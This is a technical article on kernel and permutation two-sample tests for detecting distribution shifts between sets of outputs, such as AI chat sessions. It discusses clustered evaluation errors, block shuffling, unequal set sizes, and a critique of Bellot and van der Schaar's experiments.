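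Suppose an operator compares the mean score of N such sets from last month with the mean of N sets from today, treating every score as independent. At the 5% level, the operator reports a shift when the difference exceeds 1.96 times its supposed standard deviation. The true standard deviation is √10.8 ≈ 3.29 times as large. The test therefore gives a false alarm whenever a standard normal variable Z is more than 1.96/3.29 ≈ 0.60 from zero:

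$$P(|Z|>0.60)\approx0.55$$

N cancels out of this calculation, so collecting more sets doesn't lower the false-alarm rate. Longer sets raise it, from about 14% with 5 outputs per set to 85% with 500. A pooled permutation test has the same problem.

Correlations this large are common in AI evaluation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks that contain groups of related questions. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each maths question in several languages. The last two columns below are calculated from Miller's figures using the formulas above. They assume that the groups are equal in size and that the two collections being compared use different passages or questions.

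| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered standard error ÷ naive one | Implied ρ | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.5 | 52% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.3 | 30% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.1 | 7% |

Repeated attempts at one task can be even more alike. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, mostly ran 64 attempts per question. The correlation between attempts at the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tool use and reasoning, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval. With a correlation of 0.5 and 50 attempts per question, the false-alarm rate in the comparison above would be about 70%. Replies in a session may be less correlated because users ask about different things, so operators should estimate ρ from their own logs.

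One remedy is to correct the standard error. Miller recommends a formula that adds up the covariances within each group, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups. But the usual corrections are unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* puts the false-alarm rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 groups, and gives about 50 groups as the standard minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that intervals based on the normal approximation fail for clustered questions in small samples. A permutation test on whole sets keeps its false-alarm rate at or below the nominal level even with few sets, but with too few it can't report a shift.

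### Dependence within a set and between sets

Shuffling whole sets remains valid even when the replies in a conversation depend on one another. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls the required condition whole-block exchangeability, which means that whole blocks must be interchangeable while the order inside each block stays fixed. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) gives a corresponding result for people measured repeatedly over time. Shuffling the labels of whole participants controls the false-alarm rate if those labels are exchangeable, whatever the pattern within each person's record.

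Dependence within sets affects what the test can find. A mean embedding ignores order, so a session that starts well and deteriorates has the same embedding as one with the same replies in reverse. If that difference matters, the operator can include the turn number in each reply's feature vector, or use pairs of consecutive replies as outputs. The recommended weights are also too large for long conversations, because they treat dependent replies as independent.

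Dependence between sets is more serious because it makes the shuffle invalid. Suppose 0.01 of the 0.25 variance between set means comes from conditions shared by all of a day's sessions, such as the state of the servers. The operator compares 100 sessions of 50 replies from one day with 100 from another. Each day's mean has variance 0.01 + 0.26/100 = 0.0126, where 0.26 is the variance of session means within a day. Shuffling sessions between the two days treats them as independent, so it accounts for only about 0.0026 of this variance. The true variance is 4.8 times as large, so a comparison of means gives a false alarm about 37% of the time. More sessions per day would raise that rate, just as more outputs per set did in the pooled test.

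Such daily effects can occur even with a fixed model and prompt. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had one version of GPT-4o solve the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the ten-reply averages and moved the score by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suspect server load but had no data on it, and one task on one model can't show how common the pattern is. Still, an operator comparing this morning's replies with last night's could mistake such a rhythm for a shift.

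Routing can also link sessions. NVIDIA's *Sticky Routing* describes a router that identifies a conversation by its system prompt and first user message, and keeps that conversation on one model tier. Two sessions that open with identical text get the same identifier and can share a routing decision. Sessions from one user are also likely to resemble each other, as are consecutive periods in any slowly changing process. Bellot and van der Schaar use months as sets in their climate example, although one month's weather is related to the next's.

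### Shuffling in larger blocks

If sessions from the same day are dependent, the operator can shuffle whole days, so that all of a day's sessions change label together. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015) give the general rule in *Multi-level block permutation*, which is to exclude every rearrangement that would destroy known dependence in the data.

The blocks in the shuffle can differ from the sets in the statistic. For example, an operator can compute the RMMD from sessions but shuffle whole days. This keeps the test sensitive to differences between sessions, while the threshold still allows for variation between days.

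Whether to move whole blocks or shuffle inside them depends on how the labels fall. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) works this out for a distance-based analysis of variance. If a label is the same for all of a subject's observations, the test should shuffle it between subjects. If the label varies within each subject, the test should shuffle it within subjects. Each scheme is exact when the corresponding units are exchangeable. For an AI system, this gives two main cases:

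- **Each user gets only one version of the system.** The shuffle must move whole users. With five users on each version, there are only 252 labellings.
- **Each user has sessions with both versions.** The shuffle can reassign labels among that user's own sessions. With ten users who each have two sessions per version, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, labellings. A fixed list of test prompts works in a similar way: the shuffle swaps the old and new sets of replies separately for each prompt.

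The second design removes stable differences between users, but not differences between days. If the old version's sessions all come from last month and the new version's all come from today, shuffling within users still mixes dates that may not be interchangeable. Running both versions at once and assigning sessions to them at random avoids this. The operator can then shuffle only within cells, where each cell holds the sessions from one user on one date. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) shows, in a regression setting, that shuffling within cells remains valid even if each cell has an arbitrary effect. Shuffling changes nothing in cells that contain only one version.

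Larger blocks leave fewer labellings and usually less power. For example, 600 sessions spread over three old days and three new days give only 20 labellings of whole days, so the p-value cannot go below 0.10. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) found a similar limit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* when estimating how many requests a service diverts to a cheaper model. Their confidence intervals contained the true share 92% of the time with blocks of one request, 64% with blocks of 4, and 35% with blocks of 16. Resampling whole blocks restored only part of the coverage, because there were only about five blocks. The false-alarm rate did not rise, which is expected because an honest service has no second model to divert requests to.

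*A Robust Nonparametric Framework for Detecting Repeated Spatial Patterns* (Senanayake and Jeganathan, 2025) combines the MMD with block shuffling to decide which regions of a map have the same distribution. In eight simulated settings with 100 datasets each, at most 4% of the datasets in any setting produced an error of either kind. But the regions that differed had means of 4 and 10 with a variance parameter of 1, so the simulations are weak evidence that the method detects subtle shifts. The paper also forms its blocks by grouping similar observations within each region, which doesn't guarantee that the blocks are exchangeable. Operators of AI systems can usually form better blocks, because their logs record the user, the date and often the server.

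### Testing one new set against many

Sometimes the new batch is a single set, such as one long session or one day that the operator treats as a block. With N baseline sets and one new set, there are only N + 1 labellings, one for each set that could carry the label "new". Under the null hypothesis all of them are equally likely, so

$$p\ge\frac{1}{N+1}$$

A 5% test needs at least 19 baseline sets, and a 1% test needs at least 99. Adding outputs to each set or running more random shuffles doesn't lower these minimums. The operator should try every labelling instead of shuffling at random.

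With equal weights, the test has a simple interpretation. Let r be the sum of the similarities between the set labelled "new" and the N others, and let S be the sum of K over all ordered pairs of the N + 1 sets, including self-pairs. Then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RMMD}}^2=\frac{S-2r-1}{N^2}+1-\frac{2r}{N}$$

S is the same for every labelling, so the statistic is largest for the set with the smallest r. With 19 baseline sets, the test reports a shift only if the new set is less similar to the others than any baseline set is. A small set can seem unusual just because its embedding is noisy, so the new set's size must be typical of the baseline.

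A single set also gives a test little power to detect a moderate shift. In the quality-score example, suppose every set mean rises by 0.5, one standard deviation of the latent means. Even with an unlimited baseline, a test on one new set of 50 replies would detect the shift only about 16% of the time. Infinitely many replies in that set would raise this only to 17%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from ordinary differences between sets. A significant result is also ambiguous, since an unusual session can occur without any change in the system.

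The requirement for 19 baseline sets is especially hard to meet when the blocks are long. An operator who uses whole weeks, to allow for a weekly rhythm, needs more than four months of data from an unchanged system. Anthropic made three changes that affected the quality of Claude Code between March 4 and April 16, 2026, so a stable baseline of that length may not exist. Waiting for a second new week cuts the requirement to five old weeks. Two new weeks and five old ones can be labelled in 21 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

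## What did the original experiments show?

Bellot and van der Schaar tried the set-level test on simulated data, where they knew whether there was a shift, and on climate records, where they did not. They also developed a companion test for a relationship between two kinds of set, and applied it to simulated data and to cystic fibrosis patients' records. None of the data came from an AI system.

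### The simulated waves

In the two-sample simulations, each set is a short, noisy time series. Each output is a reading of a wave at a random time t between 0 and 1:

$$x_{is}=\eta\sin(2\pi t_{is})+\varepsilon_{is},\qquad \varepsilon_{is}\sim N(0,\ \sigma_i+\sigma)$$

The amplitude η and the baseline noise variance σ were the same for every series in a collection. The extra noise variance $\sigma_i$ differed between series, so some followed the wave closely and others barely showed it. Each collection had 500 series, each with 5 to 50 readings. Bellot and van der Schaar repeated each problem 500 times at a significance level of 0.05, using 400 shuffles per test.

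They drew $\sigma_i$ from an inverse gamma distribution, which has a long right tail. The appendix to Bellot and van der Schaar's preprint gives its density,

$$f(x)=\frac{x^{-a-1}}{\Gamma(a)}\,e^{-1/x},\qquad x>0$$

but no value for the parameter a. With a = 2, for example, half the series would have $\sigma_i$ above about 0.6, and nearly 2% would have it above 5. A wave of amplitude 1 adds only 0.5 to the variance of the readings, so the choice of a largely determines how hard the problem is.

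Three experiments measured power:

- **Amplitude.** The two collections have different values of η, and σ is 0.1 in both.
- **Noise.** The two collections have different values of σ, and η is 1 in both.
- **Dimension.** Each reading is a vector. The amplitudes differ by 0.25 in the first entry, while the other entries have the same distribution in both collections. The experiment adds more and more of these uninformative entries.

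Comparing average readings would have almost no power in any of the first three experiments, because the wave and the noise both average zero whatever their size. A fourth experiment measured the false-alarm rate for different numbers of series.

### The rival tests and the results

Bellot and van der Schaar knew of no existing test that naturally handled sets of different sizes, so they converted the data for the rivals. For each series they fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve through the readings, and recorded its height at a fixed number of times. They compared the RMMD with four tests:

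- The ordinary MMD test, applied to the spline heights, with its kernel tuned for power.
- A classifier test with a recurrent neural network, which processes a series in order. The network learns to tell the two collections apart on one part of the data, and the test reports a shift if its accuracy on the rest is significantly above one half.
- A second classifier test with DeepSets, a network architecture whose result does not depend on the order of the readings.
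- A Gaussian process test by Benavoli and Mangili. It estimates a smooth curve for each collection, with a measure of uncertainty, and reports a shift if the difference between the curves is too large to be consistent with zero.

The RMMD had the highest power in all three experiments. The classifier tests came closest, but the RMMD had up to twice their power for small differences in amplitude and noise. With 500 repetitions, the standard error of a power estimate is at most 2.2 percentage points, so chance in the simulation cannot explain a gap that large. Power can only double where the other test's power is 50% or less, so the twofold gain applies to the harder problems and is not the typical advantage.

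All the tests had false-alarm rates of about 5%. If a test's true rate is 5%, an estimate from 500 repetitions will usually fall between 3% and 7%, so the experiment could not detect a true rate slightly above 5%. For the RMMD, the permutation argument already guaranteed the result, because both collections came from the same simulator and whole series were exchangeable. The experiment is a useful check on the code but gives only weak evidence of how the test behaves with real logs.

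### Where the extra power came from

Interpolation probably explains much of the RMMD's lead over the ordinary MMD test. When a series has only five noisy readings, a curve through all five reproduces their noise and can swing far from the true wave between readings. Bellot and van der Schaar suggest this explanation for their simulations of the sister test, where the lead over rival tests was much larger.

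It is less clear that interpolation held back the classifiers, because the paper describes their input in two ways. The main text says existing tests took the spline heights as input, but the appendix says the classifiers took the observed series with their time points. DeepSets can accept sets of any size, so it did not need splines. But both networks were small, with a hidden layer of size 10, and a better-tuned classifier might have narrowed the gap. The Gaussian process test was at a different disadvantage in the noise experiment because it compares average curves, which are identical in the two collections.

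Bellot and van der Schaar did not compare the set-level test with a simpler one, an MMD on the pooled readings. All three shifts change the pooled distribution, so this MMD could detect them without interpolation, and shuffling whole series could give it a valid threshold. Without that comparison, the experiments can't show whether the outer kernel improved power or whether avoiding splines was enough. The experiments also include no shift like the one in the refusal example, which a pooled test would miss. Detecting such shifts is the strongest reason to use the set-level test.

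### Did the simulations vary size, noise and nuisance?

Bellot and van der Schaar motivate the test with sets that differ in size, noise and irrelevant variation, and warn that these differences can "bias test decisions if not accounted for". The simulations include all three, but mostly in the same form for both samples being compared.

The set sizes in both collections were drawn from the same range, 5 to 50 readings. Each collection mixed small and large sets, but no experiment compared a collection of mostly small sets with one of mostly large sets. An operator would face that situation if users began to hold shorter sessions. It is harder because the test could report a shift when the only difference is the extra noise in the smaller sets' embeddings.

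In these experiments, reporting a shift when the noise level σ differed between the collections counted as a success. An operator who considers noise irrelevant, perhaps because it comes from an unreliable grader, would count the same report as a false alarm. For that operator, the test's high power in the noise experiment is evidence against using it unchanged when the noise level may differ between the two periods.

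The simulations included variation irrelevant to the shift: the differences in $\sigma_i$ between series and the uninformative entries in the dimension experiment. The RMMD still outperformed the competing methods despite both. But this variation had the same distribution in the two collections, so it could make a shift harder to detect but could not be mistaken for one. No experiment changed only a nuisance factor between the collections to check whether the test would falsely detect a shift.

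The simulated data also suited the model unusually well. Readings within a series were independent draws, unlike successive replies in a conversation. The power experiments used 500 sets on each side, so an operator with 20 sessions on each side cannot infer much about power from them.

### The cystic fibrosis study

The sister test works on pairs of sets. For example, each patient might have one set of lung measurements and one set of treatment records. The test computes how similar each pair of patients is in their lung measurements, does the same for treatment records, and checks whether patients who are alike in one tend to be alike in the other. Bellot and van der Schaar call it the RHSIC, after the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, an existing kernel measure of dependence. It uses the same weighted embeddings as the RMMD.

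The simulations paired a noisy series with a second one whose underlying curve was a function of the first, such as its square or cosine. The RHSIC had more power than the original criterion, Pearson's correlation and a coefficient based on random nonlinear projections, all of which used interpolated data.

They then applied the test to UK Cystic Fibrosis Trust records of 10,980 patients, with roughly annual check-ups between 2008 and 2015. Lung function was measured as the volume of air a patient can force out in one second, as a percentage of the volume expected from a comparable person without the disease. The test detected a relationship between lung function and both body mass index and the number of days per year on intravenous antibiotics. Doctors already knew of both relationships, so this was a check that the test could detect real ones.

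The study mainly aimed to compare weighted sets with unweighted ones. Bellot and van der Schaar removed a growing proportion of the patients who had more than four recordings, which left less information about the average patient. As they removed more of these patients, weighting sets in proportion to their size tended to give higher power than weighting them equally. To measure the false alarm rate, they shuffled the lung records between patients, which breaks any real relationship. Both versions kept this rate under control.

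This is their only experiment that isolates the effect of the weights, and its results on real data support using them. But with annual check-ups over eight years, each patient has at most about eight recordings. An operator's sessions would vary much more in length, for example from two replies to two hundred. The weights also reduce the influence of patients who joined the registry late or died early. If these patients differ medically from the others, the weighted test describes a somewhat different population.

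The study also cannot fill the gap left by the simulations, because an independence test uses a single collection of pairs and so has no second sample whose sets could be systematically smaller.

### The climate study

The only real data in the experiments on the set-level two-sample test came from the Copernicus Climate Change Service. Each set is one month in one region, and each output is a vector of 12 variables, including temperature and atmospheric pressure, at one location. A set has about 250 locations, and the number varies because some locations have gaps in their records. One collection of sets covers 1979–1999 and the other covers 1999–2019.

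The p-values were 0.0001 for South America, 0.0002 for Europe, 0.0014 for Africa, 0.016 for North America and 0.036 for South-East Asia. Bellot and van der Schaar used a level of 0.01, so they reported a change only in the first three regions. All five would count as changes at the 0.05 level used in their simulations. The stricter level is reasonable for five tests, since 0.05 divided by five is 0.01, but they do not give that reason.

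Two details of the report are inconsistent. Bellot and van der Schaar say each collection has 144 sets, one for each of 12 months over 20 years, but that would make 240. None of the five p-values can come from 400 shuffles, the number they give for the simulations. With 400 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/401, or about 0.0025, and the possible values nearest to 0.016 are 0.015 and 0.017. They must have used more shuffles or another approximation for the climate data, but they do not say which.

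A more serious problem is that the months are not exchangeable, and some ocean cycles make them dependent for years. Suppose departures from the seasonal norm have a correlation of 0.5 from one month to the next, and this correlation halves with each further month. The variance of a 20-year average is then about three times what it would be for independent months. A test that compared averages by shuffling single months would give a false alarm about 26% of the time at a nominal 5% level, and a reported p-value of 0.0002 should be about 0.03.

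Seasonal variation has the opposite effect, making the test more conservative. Each real period has equal numbers of Januaries and Julys, but a random shuffle usually does not, and this imbalance makes the shuffled statistics larger. It is unclear from the published results which effect was stronger.

Shuffling whole years would keep the seasons balanced and still leave about 138 billion ways to divide 40 years into two halves, but it would not remove dependence between years. Shuffling five-year blocks would account for more of that dependence. However, with only four blocks in each half, the p-value could not go below about 0.03, so such a test could not produce the p-values reported for Europe or South America.

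The conclusion that Europe's climate changed is surely correct, since other records document the warming well. But the study was meant to determine whether recent changes linked to human activity exceed natural variability, and comparing two periods cannot settle that, because natural variation lasting several decades could also make them differ.

Bellot and van der Schaar also ran the test on data from London and Paris alone and found no significant difference between the periods (p = 0.21). They present this as a reason to use data from the whole region. However, this result is not evidence that the climate of the two cities stayed the same, and the comparison changes the amount of data as well as the area. If each monthly set contained only those two cities' readings, it would have two outputs instead of about 250. The test could then have missed a change in London and Paris as large as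 the one it found across Europe.

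## Does the test stay valid when set sizes differ?

Set sizes can vary widely without affecting the false-alarm rate, provided they vary in the same way in both collections. A systematic difference in set size between the collections can cause false alarms. For example, an operator might collect 50 replies per prompt for a baseline but, to save money, only 5 per prompt in each daily check. With enough prompts, the set-level test would report a shift almost every day even if the system never changed.

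### When varying sizes do no harm

Suppose the same process generates every set in both collections by drawing a latent distribution, a size, and then that many outputs. Each set, including its size, is then an independent draw from one distribution over sets, so the N + M sets are exchangeable and the permutation test is exact. This holds for sets of any size, even a single output, and for any weights that depend only on the sets.

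Set size can also depend on the latent distribution. For example, users who get poor answers may give up early, so short sessions have worse replies than long ones. The test stays valid as long as this relationship was the same last month as it is today.

*A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) states the usual guarantee that the test is exact when P = Q. In the set-level test, P and Q must be the distributions of the objects whose labels the test shuffles, which are finite sets of outputs, not latent distributions. The null hypothesis $\mathcal M_P=\mathcal M_Q$ therefore does not guarantee exactness on its own, because two collections can have the same meta-distribution and still contain sets of different sizes.

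### Where the false alarms come from

The estimated embedding of a set is its true embedding plus an error, $\hat\mu_i=\mu_i+e_i$. If the outputs are independent draws from $P_i$, the error averages zero, and its expected squared length is

$$\mathbb E\lVert e_i\rVert^2=\frac{V_i}{n_i},\qquad V_i=\mathbb E\,k(x,x)-\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2$$

$V_i$ measures how widely the feature vectors of single outputs scatter around their mean. For a Gaussian inner kernel it equals $1-\lVert\mu_i\rVert^2$. The errors of two different sets are independent, so for given latent distributions

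$$\mathbb E\lVert\hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2=\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2+\frac{V_i}{n_i}+\frac{V_j}{n_j}$$

Small sets therefore look further apart than they are. The outer kernel uses these inflated distances, so the test compares two meta-distributions, each spread out by the estimation error of its own sets. If set sizes differ systematically between the two, the added spread differs too, and a characteristic outer kernel will detect that difference just as it would detect a real one.

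In the quality-score example, suppose nothing has changed, but one collection has sets of 5 and the other has sets of 50. The latent means have variance 0.25 in both, but the set averages have variance 0.45 in one and 0.27 in the other. With H = 1, the expected similarity of two sets is $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, where v is the sum of their variances:

- Two sets of 5 have v = 0.90 and an expected similarity of 0.7255.
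- Two sets of 50 have v = 0.54 and an expected similarity of 0.8058.
- A set of 5 and a set of 50 have v = 0.72 and an expected similarity of 0.7625.

The squared distance between the blurred meta-distributions is 0.7255 + 0.8058 − 2 × 0.7625, or about 0.0063. The correct value is zero.

That looks small, but the test judges it against the variation that shuffling produces. A shuffle gives each side roughly equal numbers of small and large sets, so it never reproduces the contrast between the real collections. With N sets on each side, the standard deviation of the shuffled statistic is approximately

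$$\frac{2}{N}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E[\tilde K^2]}$$

where $\tilde K$ is the outer kernel after centring, which subtracts each set's average similarity to the pool and adds back the overall average. For this mixture of sets, $\mathbb E[\tilde K^2]$ is about 0.031, and the standard deviation is about 0.5/N. The table gives the consequences, with false-alarm rates from a large-sample approximation.

| Sets on each side | Squared distance with no shift | Null standard deviation | Ratio | False-alarm rate at a nominal 5% |
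|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0063 | 0.025 | 0.25 | about 7% |
| 100 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 | 1.3 | about 25% |
| 500 | 0.0063 | 0.0010 | 6.3 | above 95% |

Collecting more sets makes the problem worse, because the null variation shrinks while the spurious distance stays the same. An operator with 20 sets on each side might never notice the problem. With 500 on each side, the number used in Bellot and van der Schaar's simulations, the test result would mostly reflect the set sizes.

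A size difference can also hide a real shift. Suppose last month's sets have 50 outputs and latent means with variance 0.25, while today's have 5 outputs and latent means with variance 0.07, so sessions have become much more alike. The set averages have variance 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27 last month and 0.07 + 0.20 = 0.27 today. Their distributions are therefore identical, and this version of the test has no power to detect the change.

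### Why size weights are not a solution

In the example above, the size weights that Bellot and van der Schaar recommend leave the squared distance at 0.0063, because all sets within each collection have the same size and so every weight is 1/N.

When a collection mixes set sizes, the weights can help or hurt by changing how much each size contributes to the blur. Suppose half of last month's sets have 5 outputs and half have 50, while all of today's have 50. With equal weights, half of last month's blurred distribution matches today's, so the difference between the two embeddings is half as large as before and the squared distance is a quarter of 0.0063, or 0.0016. Weighting sets by size gives the sets of 5 1/11 of the total weight, which reduces the squared distance to 0.0063/121, or about 0.00005.

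If all of today's sets have 5 outputs instead, equal weights again give 0.0016. But size weights put 10/11 of last month's weight on the sets whose size doesn't match today's, and the squared distance rises to 0.0052. The weights were designed to reduce variance within a collection, so they make two collections more comparable only by chance.

A common check on a test's false-alarm rate would also miss the problem. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) suggests merging the two samples, splitting them again at random and counting how often the test reports a difference. This is a sensible way to check whether a large-sample threshold is reliable, which is its intended purpose. But when the samples consist of sets, the random split gives both halves the same mix of set sizes, so the check would return a false-alarm rate of about 5% in a case where the actual rate exceeds 95%.

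A better check uses only baseline sets. The operator randomly splits them into two halves, cuts the sets in one half down to the sizes in today's data, runs the test, and repeats this many times. If the test detects a shift in well over 5% of the runs, the difference in sizes must be the cause, provided the baseline sets are exchangeable.

### What the consistency theorem requires

Bellot and van der Schaar prove that, as both the number of sets and their sizes grow, the RMMD has the same limiting distribution as an MMD computed from the true embeddings. If the estimation error vanishes in the limit, it should not matter that one side had more of it. But the proof assumes that the set sizes grow fast enough compared with the number of sets, and they don't specify how fast.

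The rate follows from the proof. Take N sets on each side. Under the null hypothesis the quantity with a stable limit is N times the squared statistic, so the proof has to show that

$$N\,\bigl|\widehat{\mathrm{RMMD}}^2-\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2\bigr|\to0$$

The proof bounds the left side by adding up the absolute error in K over all pairs of sets. (The printed bound subtracts the sum for pairs from opposite collections. It has to be added, though this doesn't affect the rate.) There are on the order of N² pairs, each error is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$, where n is the smaller set size, and the sum carries a factor of 1/N. The bound is therefore of order

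$$\frac1N\cdot N^2\cdot\frac1{\sqrt n}=\frac{N}{\sqrt n}$$

It goes to zero only if n grows faster than N². For 500 sets on each side, N² is 250,000, while the sets in the simulations had between 5 and 50 readings. When there is a real shift, the scaling is $\sqrt N$ instead of N, so n only has to grow faster than N.

With its constants included, the bound is very loose at realistic sizes. For Gaussian kernels, H = 1 and 500 sets of 50 on each side, it allows an error of at least 680 in N times the squared statistic, a quantity that averages less than 2 when there is no shift.

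The theorem is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that the test is valid when an operator's sets are systematically smaller today than last month. When set sizes have the same distribution in both samples, the theorem isn't needed for validity, because the permutation argument already shows that the test is valid at any set size.

The N² condition is also far more pessimistic than it has to be. Adding absolute errors ignores the fact that the errors in the embeddings average zero and so partly cancel. In the quality-score example, a Taylor expansion of the squared distance for sets of $n_1$ and $n_2$ outputs gives

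$$\text{squared distance}\approx\frac{3}{4}\,\frac{(1/n_1-1/n_2)^2}{(1+v)^{5/2}}$$

where v is again the sum of the two variances, 0.72 for sets of 5 and 50. If both sizes grow in proportion to n, this shrinks like 1/n², while the null standard deviation shrinks like 1/N. Their ratio is of order N/n², so the spurious distance becomes negligible once n outgrows $\sqrt N$. The same reasoning applies to any smooth outer kernel, because the first-order effect of an error with mean zero vanishes.

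When 500 sets of 50 are compared with 500 sets of 500, the squared distance is about 0.000085, a tenth of a null standard deviation. The size ratio is the same as for 5 against 50, but the false alarms almost disappear.

Researchers have already made this kind of improvement in the related field of distribution regression, which predicts a number from a distribution seen only through a sample, such as a district's vote from a sample of its residents. *Improved learning theory for kernel distribution regression with two-stage sampling* (Bachoc, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) shows that mean embeddings satisfy a "near-unbiased" condition, and uses it to prove that much smaller samples from each distribution suffice than earlier bounds implied. Its theorems concern prediction error, so they don't repair the proof for the set-level test, but they support the view that N² comes from the method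 of proof.

### The same problem with curves

Statisticians who study curves met this difficulty well before the set-level test was proposed. *Two-Sample Tests in Functional Data Analysis Starting from Discrete Data* (Hall and Van Keilegom, 2007) considers two groups of random curves, each observed with noise at a limited number of times, such as patients' conditions over several years, recorded only at clinic visits. The analyst smooths each patient's readings into a curve and tests whether the two groups of curves have the same distribution. Each curve corresponds to a latent distribution, and the number of readings corresponds to the set size.

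Their threshold comes from a bootstrap that pools the smoothed curves and draws two new groups from the pool at random. In a 2005 report version of the paper, Hall and Van Keilegom point out that the two resampled groups have the same expected distribution by construction. The real groups generally don't, even under the null hypothesis, if their observation times or smoothing differ. The statistic therefore has a bias that the bootstrap cannot reproduce, as with shuffled sets.

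Their remedy is to smooth every curve in both groups with the same bandwidth. Smoothing flattens peaks and fills in troughs, and the size of this distortion depends mainly on the bandwidth. With a common bandwidth, the main distortion is the same in both groups and cancels under the null hypothesis, which would not happen if each curve's bandwidth were tuned separately.

The choice greatly affects how many readings each curve needs. The table compares the conditions, where N is the number of curves or sets in each group. The last column shows orders of growth at N = 500 without the constants, so its numbers are not minimum sizes.

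| Condition | Set size must outgrow | At N = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bellot and van der Schaar's bound, no shift | $N^2$ | 250,000 |
| Hall and Van Keilegom, separate bandwidths | $N^{5/4}$ | 2,400 |
| Hall and Van Keilegom, common bandwidth | $N^{5/8}$ | 49 |
| Mean embeddings, quality-score example | $N^{1/2}$ | 22 |

According to the abstract of the 2007 paper, the common-bandwidth result allows sets "almost as small as the square root" of the number of curves, which is close to the rate for mean embeddings. But the constants also matter. In the quality-score example, comparing 500 sets of 22 (about the square root of 500) with 500 sets of 220 still shifts the statistic by about half a null standard deviation.

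Hall and Van Keilegom also require the ratio of the smallest set size to the largest to stay above some fixed positive number as the data grow. Sizes of 5 and 50 meet this condition, but a log in which a few sessions keep getting longer while others stay at two replies would not.

Using a common bandwidth is good practice, but it does not reduce the false alarms in the table above. The set-level test already uses the same inner kernel for every set, and averaging features does not add the kind of distortion that smoothing does. The noise term remains, since it depends on the number of readings and does not cancel.

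The simulations in the 2005 report could not have revealed this remaining problem. They compared two groups of 15, 25 or 50 curves each, with 20 readings per curve in one group and 100 in the other. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 5% with either choice of bandwidth, although separate bandwidths reduced power considerably. In the quality-score example, comparing 50 sets of 20 with 50 sets of 100 would shift the statistic by less than a twentieth of its standard deviation under the null hypothesis, which is too little for a simulation of 500 repetitions to detect.

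*Two Sample Testing for High-dimensional Functional Data* (2025), a later paper on curves, still has to assume that the reconstructed curves are good enough for its test to work as intended.

### Cutting every set to a common size

The simplest fix is to make the set sizes equal. The operator chooses a size $n_0$, keeps that many outputs from every set and discards the rest before computing any embeddings or bandwidths. Suppose the outputs in a set are independent draws from its latent distribution, and the set sizes are independent of the latent distributions. Under the null hypothesis, each reduced set then consists of $n_0$ draws from a latent distribution that was itself drawn from the common meta-distribution. The reduced sets are therefore exchangeable, so the permutation test is exact again. In the example, both collections of set averages would have variance 0.45.

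Reducing 500 sets of 50 outputs to sets of 5 discards 22,500 of the 25,000 outputs and makes every embedding as noisy as those from the smallest sets, which reduces power. An operator could choose a larger $n_0$ and drop the sets smaller than that, but this is risky when set size is related to output quality. If a new fault makes users quit after two replies, dropping sessions with fewer than five replies removes the sessions that show the fault.

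With conversations, it also matters which replies are kept. Five replies drawn at random from a session of fifty will include late turns, which a five-reply session never reaches. If late replies differ from early ones, random selection makes long and short sessions incomparable. Keeping the first five replies of every session avoids this, and the test remains exact even when replies depend on one another, provided a session's length is unrelated to its content.

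### Combining several cuts

With a single random cut, the result depends partly on which outputs are kept. The operator can repeat the cut many times, but then needs a rule for combining the p-values, which are strongly dependent because they all come from the same sets. Reporting the smallest p-value would inflate the false-alarm rate.

One safe rule is to report a shift only if at least half of the cuts give a p-value of α/2 or less. Under the null hypothesis, each cut gives such a p-value with probability at most α/2, so the expected share of these cuts is at most α/2. By Markov's inequality, the share reaches one half with probability at most α, whatever the dependence between the cuts. The rule is conservative. At α = 0.05, it behaves like a single test at the 2.5% level if the cuts mostly agree.

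Averaging the statistic over the cuts and running one permutation test on the average would avoid this penalty, but the test would not be exact. Twenty cuts of a 50-output set to size 5 give twenty different subsets, while twenty cuts of a 5-output set give the same five outputs every time. The collections of cuts therefore still depend on the original set size, so they aren't exchangeable. Averaging does remove the bias, since each cut has the same expected statistic under every labelling, but the spread of the average can differ between the real labelling and the shuffled ones. This may be a reasonable trade-off for most purposes, although the operator would have to check the false-alarm rate by simulation.

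### Shuffling among sets of similar size

Another repair keeps all the data but restricts the shuffle. The operator groups the sets into size bands and swaps the labels "last month" and "today" only within a band, so every shuffled collection has the same number of sets from each band as the real one. If all sets in a band have the same size, the size difference biases every shuffled statistic in the same way as the real one, and the test is exact.

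That constant bias raises the threshold, so it is better to compute a separate RMMD within each band and add them up. Each term then compares only samples from the same band, and the sum has no bias.

The bands have to be narrow where sets are small, because the noise variance is proportional to 1/n and changes fastest there. In the quality-score example with 500 sets on each side, comparing sets of 5 outputs with sets of 10 shifts the statistic by about 1.6 null standard deviations, while comparing sets of 40 with sets of 50 shifts it by less than 0.01. Bands of equal width in 1/n are a sensible default.

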